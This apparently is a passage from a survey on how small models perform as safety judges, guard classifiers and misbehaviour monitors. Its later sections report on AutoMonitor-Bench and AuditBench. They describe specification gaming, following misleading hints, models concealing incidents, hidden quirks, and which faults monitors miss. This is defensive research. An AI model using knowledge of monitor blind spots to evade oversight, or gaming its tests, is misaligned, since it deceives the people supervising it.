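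Gemma 4 26B, which uses about 4 billion parameters per token, was the exception. It followed the format, used the low end of the scale and caught 31% of the failures.

Keeman and Keeman argue that the fault lies in the judge's disposition, not its capability, so a judge may detect a problem and still not penalise it. They say that large laboratories deliberately train their best models to grade critically and use the whole scale, while ordinary chat training rewards agreeableness, which leads a judge to give high scores. Because a failure is defined as a low score, even a modest upward shift in scores can reduce recall almost to zero.

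Going from 8B to 14B within the Qwen3 family made almost no difference, and leniency also appears in far more capable models. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged failures in 9.7% of crisis messages, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 30.8%. The prompt told judges to give "performative" warmth no more than 3 for empathy, yet all three closed judges often gave such messages a 4 or 5, so greater capability did not prevent them from failing to apply the criteria.

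But the results for Qwen3 14B don't fit the argument very well. If the model detected problems and merely scored them too leniently, it should still have tended to give worse messages lower scores. Across all 3,000 messages, however, the rank correlation between its overall scores and those of the closed judges was only 0.01. Keeping every score between 4 and 5 would weaken the correlation, but it probably wouldn't eliminate it. The model may have been unable to tell good messages from bad ones. The comparison of 8B with 14B also covers a narrow range of sizes, and Gemma 4 is newer than the models that failed, so it could have succeeded as much because it is a better model as because it is more critical.

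### What training the judge achieved

If the problem is disposition, modest training should fix it. The Keemans trained Gemma 4 26B on about 2,767 examples, which took less than five hours on one graphics processor. The target scores were a weighted average of the three closed judges' scores. For each aspect, they gave more weight to the judges they trusted most. They based the weights largely on one psychologist's ratings of 173 messages, which they kept out of the training.

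The first version wrote readable JSON for 96.9% of messages but nearly always left out the last field, which was the crisis field. Cohen's kappa for agreement with the target on crises fell from 0.65 to 0.03, then rose to 0.84 when the field was moved earlier. An ordinary coverage figure would not have shown the omission, so coverage has to be counted for each field a user depends on.

This second version was too harsh about advice and dependence. To make up for the rarity of failures, the Keemans had repeated every failing example three times, but 92% of the failures concerned advice or dependence. The model saw these problems about twice as often as they really occurred and learned to find them everywhere. For the final version, they repeated only the rarer kinds of failure:

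| Measure | Before training | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 22% | 49% |
| Agreement on crises (kappa) | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on overall score | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on empathy | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Agreement on dependence | 0.78 | 0.735 |
| Agreement on advice | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Agreement on the scores is measured by intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement. The final judge also caught 92% of crises while flagging 14% of messages, compared with 12% in the target. It still missed 335 of 652 failures, though only 34 of those involved poor handling of a crisis. It could plausibly serve as a first screen to find conversations that a person should review, but it can't work alone.

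These figures measure agreement with a target built from other models and one psychologist, who also helped to design the test. The Keemans computed them over all 3,000 messages, apparently including those they had trained on, so the judge may do worse on new conversations. The result also supports the disposition argument less than it seems to, because they started from the one open model that could already tell good messages from bad. Training Qwen3 14B the same way would have been a better test.

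### Judging right and wrong answers

*SLMJury* gives a much more favourable picture of small judges. Each of its 16 judges saw a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. The questions covered mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge made 64,824 judgements in each of two settings. It could write at most 10 tokens in one, and could reason for up to 8,192 tokens before judging in the other.

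All the top judges had coverage above 99.8% in both settings, and the lowest coverage, from Llama 3.2 1B, was still 94%. Phi-4 14B was the most accurate, at 89.6%, and Qwen3 4B was close, at 87.8%.

Llama 3.1 8B had 22% coverage in the Keemans' test, where it had to write a chain of reasoning followed by JSON with seven fields, but 99.98% here, where it only had to write a one-word verdict. Low coverage can be a problem with the prompt as much as with the model, so it is worth trying a simpler format before giving up on a small judge.

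*SLMJury* is weak evidence about safety, though, because its judges were given the correct answer and on many items only had to compare two numbers or labels. A safety judge has no correct answer to compare with. Phi-4, the most accurate judge in *SLMJury*, was one of those that caught nothing in the Keemans' test.

The comparison of short and long verdicts gave mixed results. On mathematics, short verdicts did better for 8 of the 13 judges that could be run both ways, typically by two to seven points on a given dataset. On general reasoning, long verdicts did better for 8 of 13. Qwen3 4B rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Averaged over all the questions, the effect in the Qwen3 family also depended on size:

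| Accuracy of Qwen3 judges (%) | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 tokens | 67.9 | 84.1 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| Up to 8,192 tokens | 76.4 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.9 |

Reasoning helped the smallest models and slightly hurt the two largest. Llama models showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5 7B gained nine points from reasoning, so the pattern isn't general. The two settings also used different prompts, and the short one told judges to look only at the final answer. Some of the difference may therefore come from the instructions rather than the length.

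Short verdicts use fewer output tokens than reasoning does. *SLMJury* estimates up to nearly 800 times fewer, but this assumes that a reasoning judge uses all 8,192 tokens, which it usually won't need to. Reasoning added at most 3.5 points for Qwen3 judges on RewardBench's safety pairs, so a short verdict seems a sensible default for a safety filter, though it makes sense to test reasoning on one's own cases.

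*SLMJury* also gave the judges personas in their instructions, such as a strict or a lenient examiner. The lenient persona told the judge to award partial credit and forgive errors. When the judges gave short verdicts, this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.2 points and Qwen3 14B's by only 0.1. *SLMJury* counts Qwen3 14B's result as robustness, which is reasonable when there is a correct answer. But a safety judge that hardly reacts to instructions to be more lenient may also fail to react when a company gives it a more permissive policy. The test can't show whether a judge sensibly resisted the instructions or just ignored them.

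### What the judge has to see

A judge can only apply a criterion if it has the material the criterion refers to. For example, if a company's policy forbids a chatbot from contradicting the company's medical leaflets, a judge that never sees the leaflets can't enforce the rule, however capable it is. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much this matters by giving the same judges more or less material.

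In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked judges whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims passed. Guessing would score 50%. Without the document, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.5–58.7%. With it, they scored 77.5–79.5%. Providing the document raised scores by about twenty points, while the choice of judge changed them by about two, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash.

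Kumar and colleagues tested judges on answers written from retrieved passages. Judges that saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, kept 98% of the recall they had with the whole document, though false alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer. Requiring judges to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint cut false alarms to 2.88 with almost no loss of recall. Shorter prompts could help small judges, which tend to struggle with long ones, but all the language models tested as judges were closed. Kumar and colleagues also built a judge from DeBERTa, a small open model that writes no text and only checks whether one statement follows from another. On answers written from retrieved passages, it found about as many errors as Gemini Flash with a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their source, it flagged almost everything,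 including 92% of the correct ones.

Supplying the passages as evidence raised the share of errors the judge found by 32 points. On the same kind of answers, stating what counted as an error did not help the judge find more, but it removed 3.6 false alarms per correct answer. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as word limits, a detailed list of 25 types of requirement raised recall by 7.7 points but also raised the false alarm rate by 19 points. Safety policies often contain long lists of hazards, which might well have the same effect.

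Extra material sometimes made judges less accurate. When judges checked news summaries against the original article, adding a correct human-written summary lowered balanced accuracy from 76.9% to 61.8%. The judges started to flag true sentences that the human summary left out. A reference answer in a safety prompt could cause a similar problem, since there are many acceptable ways to refuse a request or give careful advice. Reference answers did help on questions with only one right answer.

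A judge with no source material flagged 20% of correct answers when given only the answer, and 54% when also given the user's question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer and mark down anything different. If so, the judge was silently answering the request instead of judging the response. However, the two prompts also differed in wording, which may explain some of the increase.

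Kumar and colleagues also had models revise their answers after reading a judge's complaints, and used a program to count how many of the user's requirements the new answers met. The share of requirements met fell by 12 points when the judge saw none of them, but rose by 4.2 points when it saw about 63% of them and by 4.8 when it saw them all. In another run, the judge saw the user's basic request but not the detailed requirements, and the share fell by 8 points. A safety judge that sees the conversation but not the operator's rules for the chatbot is in much the same position.

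### Checking one requirement at a time

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) asks judges for a separate verdict on each requirement in an instruction, such as "exactly two sentences" or "avoids the letter e", because a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show which criteria the judge used. The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 requirements, and people labelled each requirement as met, partly met or not met.

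Accuracy on this test is almost meaningless. People labelled 555 of the 653 requirements as met, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. Qwen3.5 4B scored 85.3%, and GPT-5.2 scored only 77.5–80.9%. Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, on which the judge that always says "yes" would get about 0.31:

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdicts that changed in five runs |
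|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.441 | 35.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 85.3% | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.5% | 0.518 | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5% | 0.592 | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1% | 0.607 | 5.7% |

All of these judges ran without reasoning. Qwen3.5 4B scored slightly higher on macro-F1 than one closed model and much lower than the other two. It may have had an advantage because a model from the same family, a Qwen3 4B, wrote the answers. Judges were generally good at confirming that an answer met a requirement but much worse at noticing when an answer only partly met it, and they often accepted such answers. A safety judge with the same weakness would pass answers that begin with a refusal but then give part of the dangerous information.

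The large differences in the last column come from runs at temperature 1. At temperature 0, putting the same requirements in a different order or layout changed 6.3% of Qwen3.5 4B's verdicts, about the same as for the closed models. It changed 10.5% of Llama 3.2 3B's readable verdicts, but 27.6% when unreadable outputs counted as changes, because rearranging the prompt often broke Llama's output format.

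These results provide little evidence about the effect of size. The only two open judges are very small models from different families and generations, and the closed judges' parameter counts have not been made public. It would be useful to run the same test on models from one family, ranging from 7B to 70B.

### A threshold or a measure of quality

A judge must produce readable verdicts to be useful, but high coverage doesn't make it accurate. In *SLMJury*, 11 of the 13 judges with short verdicts had coverage of at least 99.95%, but their accuracy ranged from 74% to 90%, so a user could not have chosen among them by coverage. In the Keemans' test, the models with clean output were the most lenient. Low coverage still matters a great deal, because a judge that returns no verdict on half of the unsafe cases, whether its output is unreadable or it refuses to answer, can catch at most half of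 them.

Even when a judge follows the required format, how well it applies its criteria still matters. Qwen3 4B had no trouble with the format, and the safety rubric still helped it a lot on RewardBench. General tests of instruction-following, such as IFEval, may not measure this skill well, because deciding whether an answer breaks a rule about medical advice can take much more understanding than keeping to a word limit.

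## Small models trained to classify unsafe content

A written rubric helps a general model because it explains what the labellers wanted. A guard model learns this from labelled examples instead, so it doesn't need a long prompt and may not need many parameters. However, it may recognise only the kinds of harm in those examples.

### How developers make a guard model

Developers begin with a taxonomy, a list of harms with a definition of each. Google's ShieldGemma covers six: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and obscenity. The definitions include exceptions, such as for medical terms. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has nine categories, including copyright violation and politically sensitive topics.

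The next step is to collect and label requests and answers. For *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Google started with 134,000 examples, about 120,000 of them written by language models. Software then picked 15,000, favouring those that were hard for an existing model to classify and avoiding near-duplicates. Three people labelled each one, and Google used the majority label. It trained on 10,500 of the examples and kept the rest for testing. IBM also had people label hard cases. For *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), three people labelled each of 7,000 examples, IBM trained a first version of the guard, and people then labelled 1,000 more cases for which that version's predictions were uncertain.

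Developers now use larger models for most of the labelling. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million examples, with missing labels filled in by a vote among several larger Qwen models. Against human labels, the votes had an F1 score above 90 out of 100. Models trained to be safe rarely write unsafe answers, so the Qwen team generated those with a base model, which has not had that training. The team also wrote pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Training sets have grown from 13,997 examples for Meta's first Llama Guard in 2023 to 2.8 million for Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard in 2026, according to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that lists guard models and their data.

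Developers then fine-tune an existing model by continuing its training on the new examples. Each example contains the policy, the text to judge and a question such as "Does this violate the policy?" Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct label more probable. Padhi and colleagues got better results starting from a model that already followed instructions than from a base model. They suspect that its earlier safety training had taught it something about the difference between acceptable and unacceptable text.

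Many guards answer with a single token, "yes" or "no", and the software turns the probabilities of the two into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.6, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.33. A user would flag this case with a threshold of 0.3 but not with one of 0.5. Reading the score from the probabilities also avoids most of the formatting failures seen in small general judges.

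The mix of safe and unsafe training examples affects how strict the guard is. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples made the guard pass more borderline cases. The team used this effect to train stricter and looser versions, and labeled cases "controversial" when the versions disagreed. Users can treat these cases as safe or unsafe, and the better choice depends on the benchmark. On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, the 8B guard has an F1 of 82.8 if controversial cases count as safe and 68.9 if they count as unsafe. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, its F1 is 76.0 if they count as safe and 91.4 if they count as unsafe.

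### Fixed categories and policies read at run time

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard each learn one taxonomy of harms in training, which is a problem for a company whose rules cover something else. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of refunds, which ordinary lists of harms don't include. Air Canada had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

Hoover and colleagues built DynaBench, a test of 543 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation comes with a policy, typically of about ten rules such as "Do not give discounts", and the judge must classify whether the chatbot broke any of them. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 13.1, even though the researchers added a custom category for policy violations to its prompt. The general model Qwen3 8B scored 60.7. GuardReasoner 8B, a guard model that can reason before giving its verdict, scored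 51.1 without reasoning and only 22.0 with it, perhaps because it had learned to reason about a fixed set of harms.

The researchers also trained the same model, Qwen3 4B, on different data. WildGuard in this table is an ordinary safety test:

| Examples in the main training stage | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| 40,000 on safety | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| 40,000 on custom policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
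| 40,000, half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| 80,000, half of each | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Safety training almost doubled the score on safety but barely helped with custom policies. Training on custom policies, which included no list of harms, helped with both. Learning to check text against written rules seems to carry over to safety much better than the reverse. The final DynaGuard models use both kinds of training data.

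Two guard families from 2026 go further by training the model on the same text under different rules. For *SingGuard* (2026), Ant Group's developers broaden a rule, narrow it or add an exemption, and then work out the correct label again. The label can change in either direction between safe and unsafe, so the guard can't succeed by memorising which texts are bad. On tests with changing rules, the 8B guard was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model of the same size.

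The developers of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) used a similar method and compared their 8B guard with general Qwen3 models on new rules for an online shop:

| Judge | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 32% | 49 |
| Qwen3 32B, no reasoning | 72% | 81 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 86% | 92 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 91% | 95 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 84% | 91 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 64% | 77 |

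Reasoning adds little when Qwen3 judges familiar kinds of harm, but on the first test it made the 8B model better than a 32B model that answered without reasoning. Training gave the 8B guard nearly the same benefit without the extra computation. The second test, which broadened or narrowed existing categories, was much harder. Precision was between 50% and 65% for every judge, so at least a third of their flags were wrong. Alibaba wrote both tests and trained its guard on rules generated in a similar way, so the comparison with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is not neutral.

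### What a sixfold difference in size bought OpenAI

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 20B and 120B. Both are general gpt-oss models trained further to label text by reasoning from a policy in the prompt. According to its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI did not reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. A reviewer should not assume that the written reasoning accurately explains the verdict.

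OpenAI's main test gives the model several policies at once and asks for a verdict under each. A case counts as correct only if every verdict matches the reference label, so scores fall quickly as policies are added. If a model is right on each policy with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, its accuracy on $k$ policies is

$$p^k.$$

OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. With ten, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score about 46%. A low score on this test is therefore compatible with fairly good individual verdicts. These are the results, with two public tests for comparison:

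| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

The 120B safeguard model scored 2.7 points higher than the 20B model on the main test and no higher on the public tests. Without safety training, the two sizes scored almost the same on the main test. The training added 11.5 points at 20B and 13.8 at 120B. If each item required correct judgments on all ten policies and errors were independent, raising accuracy on each policy from 92.0% to 92.6% would account for the 2.7-point difference.

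The models are more alike than their sixfold difference in size suggests. Both use only a few billion parameters per token, so they differ much less in computation than in memory. Two models of these sizes that used all their parameters for every token might differ more.

Both safeguard models also scored above gpt-5-thinking on the main test, though the 20B model's lead of 0.4 points is too small to mean much. OpenAI calls this surprising given their small size, but it is less so if their training resembled the test, which uses OpenAI's own policies and labels. Gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than both on ToxicChat, where OpenAI used a short handwritten prompt.

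### Results by size within each family

Several developers have released guards in more than one size and tested them on the same data. The table gives F1 scores, which are comparable only along a row:

| Guard family | Test | 0.6–2B | 4B | 8–9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (2024) | Google's requests | 82.5 | | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | Google's answers | 74.3 | | 75.3 | 75.8 |
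| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | Combined public tests | 65.6 | | 71.0 | |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2024) | Combined public tests | 67.4 | | 75.8 | |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | English requests | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | English answers | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 | |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | Multilingual requests | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 | |
| DynaGuard (2025) | Standard safety tests | 79.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 | |
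| DynaGuard (2025) | Custom policies | 65.2 | 72.0 | 73.1 | |
| YuFeng-XGuard (2026) | Standard requests | 82.5 | | 82.8 | |
| YuFeng-XGuard (2026) | Standard answers | 84.8 | | 85.7 | |
| YuFeng-XGuard (2026) | Multilingual answers | 80.7 | | 83.8 | |

The 2024 models are mainly of historical interest, but one of their results shows that a higher F1 does not always mean fewer missed cases. Granite Guardian's 8B version caught slightly fewer unsafe cases than the 2B version (73.5% against 74.7%), and its F1 was higher only because its precision was 78% rather than 61%. For every unsafe case it caught, the 2B guard raised 0.63 false alarms and the 8B guard 0.28, so people reviewing the flagged cases would have had much less to read with the larger model. Even the 8B guard caught only 68% of unsafe cases when its threshold allowed a false alarm rate of about 10%.

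In the newer families, size makes very little difference on standard tests in English. Qwen3Guard gains about two points between 0.6B and 8B, while changing how controversial cases are treated shifts the score by 14 or 15 points. The gains from size are larger in other languages. On one set of multilingual requests, with controversial cases counted as unsafe, the 8B model's F1 was higher than the 0.6B model's by 1.9 points in English and 12.7 in Arabic. About 22% of the training examples were in English and 5% in Arabic. The larger model probably knew more Arabic before this training, which would help most where training examples were few.

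Custom policies show a similar pattern. The 8B version of DynaGuard scored less than two points higher than the 1.7B version on standard safety tests, but eight points higher on DynaBench. SingGuard's developers likewise found that their 2B model lagged behind the 8B version most on new rules, exemptions and rare harms. They tried to close the gap by having the 2B model write its own answers while the 8B model corrected its choice of each token.

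Training small models to imitate larger ones complicates comparisons of size. Alibaba trained the 0.6B YuFeng-XGuard to imitate the 8B version, so its good scores partly reflect what the larger model had learned. The scores show that a very small model can hold this skill, but not that it could have learned it without the larger model. Alibaba also left out the training on changing policies for the 0.6B version, so the near-tie between the two on standard requests doesn't show how the smaller model would handle a new rule.

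Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 9B parameters or fewer, the bottom of the range that counts as small here. ShieldGemma is the only family that extends from there to 27B. In the Qwen Team's tests, F1 was nearly the same for the 9B and 27B versions on English requests (70.4 and 70.0), but the 27B version scored higher on English answers (65.9, up from 62.2) and multilingual requests (61.4, up from 55.4). This fits the pattern in the newer families, but ShieldGemma is a single, older family with a narrow taxonomy. No comparable results exist for a current guard model at 8B, 30B and 70B.

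### Two small tests of a specialist judge

Most guard models look for recognisable harms, such as instructions for making weapons. In 2026, an independent researcher tested whether a 2B model could learn the subtler task of detecting that training had made another model slightly untrustworthy. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 12B on insecure code and another on secure code. Earlier work had shown that training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The judge, Gemma 2 2B, learned to score other examples from the same code collection, with 100 for insecure and 0 for secure.

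The judge then read the two models' answers to everyday questions, such as whether deli meat is safe to eat during pregnancy if it looks fresh. It gave slightly higher scores to the model trained on insecure code, a statistically significant difference. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor Gemma 2 2B without the training could tell the two models apart. On new coding tasks, the trained judge and Sonnet did about equally well, but the judge missed insecure uses of the commands `eval` and `exec`, which were not in its training examples. An earlier version of the judge had reacted to any fine-tuning, harmful or not, which the researcher discovered only by adding the model trained on secure code as a control.

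The second experiment was more realistic and less encouraging. It used AuditBench, a test by researchers at Anthropic in which an AI investigator questions a version of Llama 3.3 70B to find its hidden quirk, such as a secret loyalty. The researcher trained the 2B judge further on 413 examples and gave it to the investigator, Claude Sonnet, as a tool. Sonnet used it in every investigation, but mostly to check answers it had already chosen to probe. When the prompt required Sonnet to use the judge early, its success rate in a small trial rose from 48% to 60%.

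The overall gain disappeared in a larger trial with 25 investigations per quirk. The judge significantly helped Sonnet find one quirk but significantly hurt its chances of finding another, by drawing it away from a correct line of enquiry. Some of the judge's training examples had come from these two quirks. It gave no clear benefit on two other quirks that had supplied none. The judge also didn't save money, because Sonnet accounted for at least 97% of the cost and needed just as many steps with the judge as without it. Requiring Sonnet to use the judge early raised the cost by 17%.

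One person ran these experiments with one kind of judge, and the first used only one pair of judged models. The results suggest that a very small specialist model can detect things that a much stronger general model misses, but that its success in one setting is a poor predictor of its success in another. A cheaper judge saves much money only if judging was a large part of the total cost.

### Whether specialisation makes a judge too narrow

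The argument for specialisation is that a safety judge doesn't need to write essays or prove theorems, so it can do without most of what a large model knows. Standard tests in English support this. A guard model with fewer than 1B parameters scores within about two points of an 8B guard with the same training, and OpenAI's training improved scores several times as much as a sixfold increase in size did.

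The counterargument is that these tests resemble the training data. Specialised guards do much worse when the task changes, as they did on DynaBench and when Biskupski and Kleber gave them unfamiliar criteria. A change of format alone can also make them do worse. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on records of agents' actions and on policies supplied at run time. A guard trained for agent records did best on those but was weaker on policies, and one trained for policies did well on them but failed on agent records. Every public guard also had at least one unfamiliar format in which its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by more than 30 points on average, so users could not rely on high confidence to identify trustworthy verdicts.

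But Pham and colleagues also found this narrowness easy to reduce. They took 1,000 labelled cases and rewrote each in several forms, including a conversation, the record of one agent and the record of several agents working together. They then trained Qwen3Guard 0.6B to classify every form correctly and to produce similar internal representations for all forms of the same case. Its F1 rose by 57 points on agent records and by 61 and 18 points on two tests with supplied policies. It fell by only 0.35 points on ordinary requests and answers. The original guard evidently had enough parameters to do much better on these tasks but had not been trained on them.

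A guard's size may still limit how many skills it can combine. In Hoover and colleagues' experiments, the 4B model scored 79.6 on WildGuard after safety training alone, but 74.5 after the larger mixed training that also taught it custom policies. DynaGuard 8B, also given the mixed training, scored 80.8 on WildGuard and 73.1 on DynaBench. Doubling the size may have let it learn custom policies without getting worse at safety classification, but there is no 8B model with safety training alone to compare it with.

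When a company chooses a judge, how often its rules change may matter more than the judge's number of parameters. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. A company with stable rules and that many examples can probably use a very small guard, at least in a language the examples cover well. If its rules change every few weeks, the labels will be out of date before it has collected them, and it will need a judge that can read the new policy.

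## Judging a model more capable than the judge

Most tests of safety judges use text from models that are no stronger than the judge. When a company uses a small open model to check its best model, the judge is the weaker of the two, and the stronger model may write code or chemistry that the judge can barely follow.

### Why a weaker judge might be enough

The main argument for trusting a weaker judge is that recognising a fault is easier than producing the work. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one by looking for repeated digits. Similarly, a model that couldn't write a convincing phishing email may easily detect a request for a password in one. If this holds for safety in general, the judge only has to be good enough to detect the fault, however capable the judged model is.

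In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite view, that more sophisticated answers require stronger judges. They give this as a reason for building a new test of judges, but they did not measure it.

Both views can be right, because some faults are much easier to see than others. A judge can spot openly harmful text, such as instructions for making a poison, even if it can't tell whether the recipe works. It has to recognise the subject and see that the answer helps with it.

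A subtle flaw in code is in the text the judge reads too, but the judge has to understand the program well enough to see how someone could exploit it. The judge also has to check every line, whereas the author only had to insert one flaw.

A shortcut may have no visible fault. For example, a model might copy a leaked answer and write plausible reasoning that leads to it. The judge may have to solve the problem itself to discover that the reasoning doesn't support the answer. In that case, recognising the fault is about as hard as solving the problem, so the argument for using a weaker judge fails.

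### How 22 monitors did on the same cases

AutoMonitor-Bench, which Yang and colleagues published in January 2026, contains examples of all three. Of its 3,010 paired cases, 1,172 cover safety and permission violations (harmful answers and insecure code), 962 cover sycophancy and bias (mostly from following a misleading hint), and 876 cover specification gaming.

The harmful answers come from an older dataset in which people picked the better of two answers to each request. The insecure code comes from a synthetic dataset with a secure and an insecure program for each task. For sycophancy, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 answered questions with and without a misleading hint, and Yang and colleagues kept the cases in which the hint changed a right answer to a wrong one. For specification gaming, they prompted GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with a temptation, such as a note that the system would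 accept the model's own report of whether its code had passed the tests.

None of these models is strong by current standards, and several monitors were more capable than the models they judged. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which faults are hard to detect than of how a capability gap affects judging.

Yang and colleagues tested 12 proprietary and 10 open monitors, most of which cost less than $10 per million output tokens. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and false alarm rates varied about as much. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed relatively little, while Qwen3 0.6B and Mixtral 8x7B missed a lot but raised fewer false alarms.

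Across all 22 monitors, the correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54, so monitors that missed less tended to flag more benign cases. But differences in false-alarm rate account for only 29% of the variation in miss rate (the square of the correlation), and many monitors were worse than others on both measures. GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast had some of the best combinations of the two rates.

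Proprietary models had most of the best combinations of miss rate and false alarm rate, while open models tended to have either many misses or many false alarms. This doesn't show that being open makes a model a worse monitor, because the open group includes very small and old models, and the paper lists DeepSeek and GLM as proprietary although their developers publish the weights. The open model gpt-oss-120b had one of the lowest false alarm rates of any model.

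Comparisons within a model family are more useful. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B both had unusually high false alarm rates despite an almost ninefold difference in parameters, probably because of the training they share. Two versions of Qwen3 4B are the same size but were trained differently, and the one trained to reason at length missed far less than the ordinary one.

Yang and colleagues also give detailed results for Qwen3 8B. The last column in this table, worked out from the other two, is balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 50%:

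| Fault | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 17% | 40% | 72% |
| Insecure code | 15% | 40% | 73% |
| Following a wrong hint, questions | 60% | 5% | 68% |
| Following a wrong hint, reasoning problems | 53% | 8% | 69% |
| Specification gaming, written answers | 37% | 13% | 75% |
| Specification gaming, code | 43% | 47% | 55% |

The 8B model caught most of the harmful answers and insecure programs, but it also flagged two in five of the benign ones. Some of the false alarms on answers may be due to wrong labels, since the better of two answers is labelled benign but can still be harmful. This doesn't explain the false alarms on code, where the benign program is meant to be secure.

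With misleading hints, by contrast, the judge rarely raised a false alarm but missed more than half of the cases. To catch them, it would often have had to know that the final answer was wrong.

The judge did little better than guessing on specification gaming in code, which fits the idea that shortcuts are hard to recognise, but it did best on specification gaming in written answers. Many of those cases are probably easier to spot because the fault is in the text, for example when a model agrees to keep quiet about an incident to avoid a panic. The judge's performance seems to depend more on how visible the fault is than on its category.

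Yang and colleagues also tried asking the monitors to quote evidence for each accusation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the miss rate from 15% to 7% but raised the false alarm rate from 36% to 58%. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern, and they conclude that better prompts mainly exchange one kind of error for the other. Their own figures contain an exception that matters here. Qwen3 14B, the one small open model in this comparison, improved on both measures:

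| Prompt for Qwen3 14B | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 30% | 39% | 66% |
| Verdict with quoted evidence | 20% | 36% | 72% |
| Verdict after labelled examples | 30% | 29% | 71% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's best prompt raised its balanced accuracy to about 75%, closing most of the gap. One model is not much evidence, but asking for quotations is easy to try.

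### Training a small monitor on known faults

Yang and colleagues tested whether a monitor trained on many examples of familiar misbehaviour would also catch unfamiliar kinds. Using a training set of 153,581 examples, they trained several copies of Qwen3 4B, some on one kind of misbehaviour and one on the whole set. Specification gaming served as the unfamiliar kind.

Training on insecure code cut the model's miss rate on insecure code from 59% to 0%, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but raised its miss rate on specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. Training on the whole set brought that rate to 70%, still worse than no training. A copy trained on question-and-answer cases of sycophancy missed little in almost any category, but only because it flagged nearly everything, with false alarm rates of 64–93%.

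Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B and got the same pattern, so doubling the size did not solve the problem. For this model, they also report false alarms:

| Qwen3 8B | Insecure code: misses | Insecure code: false alarms | Gaming in code: misses | Gaming in code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 40% | 43% | 47% |
| After training on insecure code | 0.3% | 3% | 90% | 1% |

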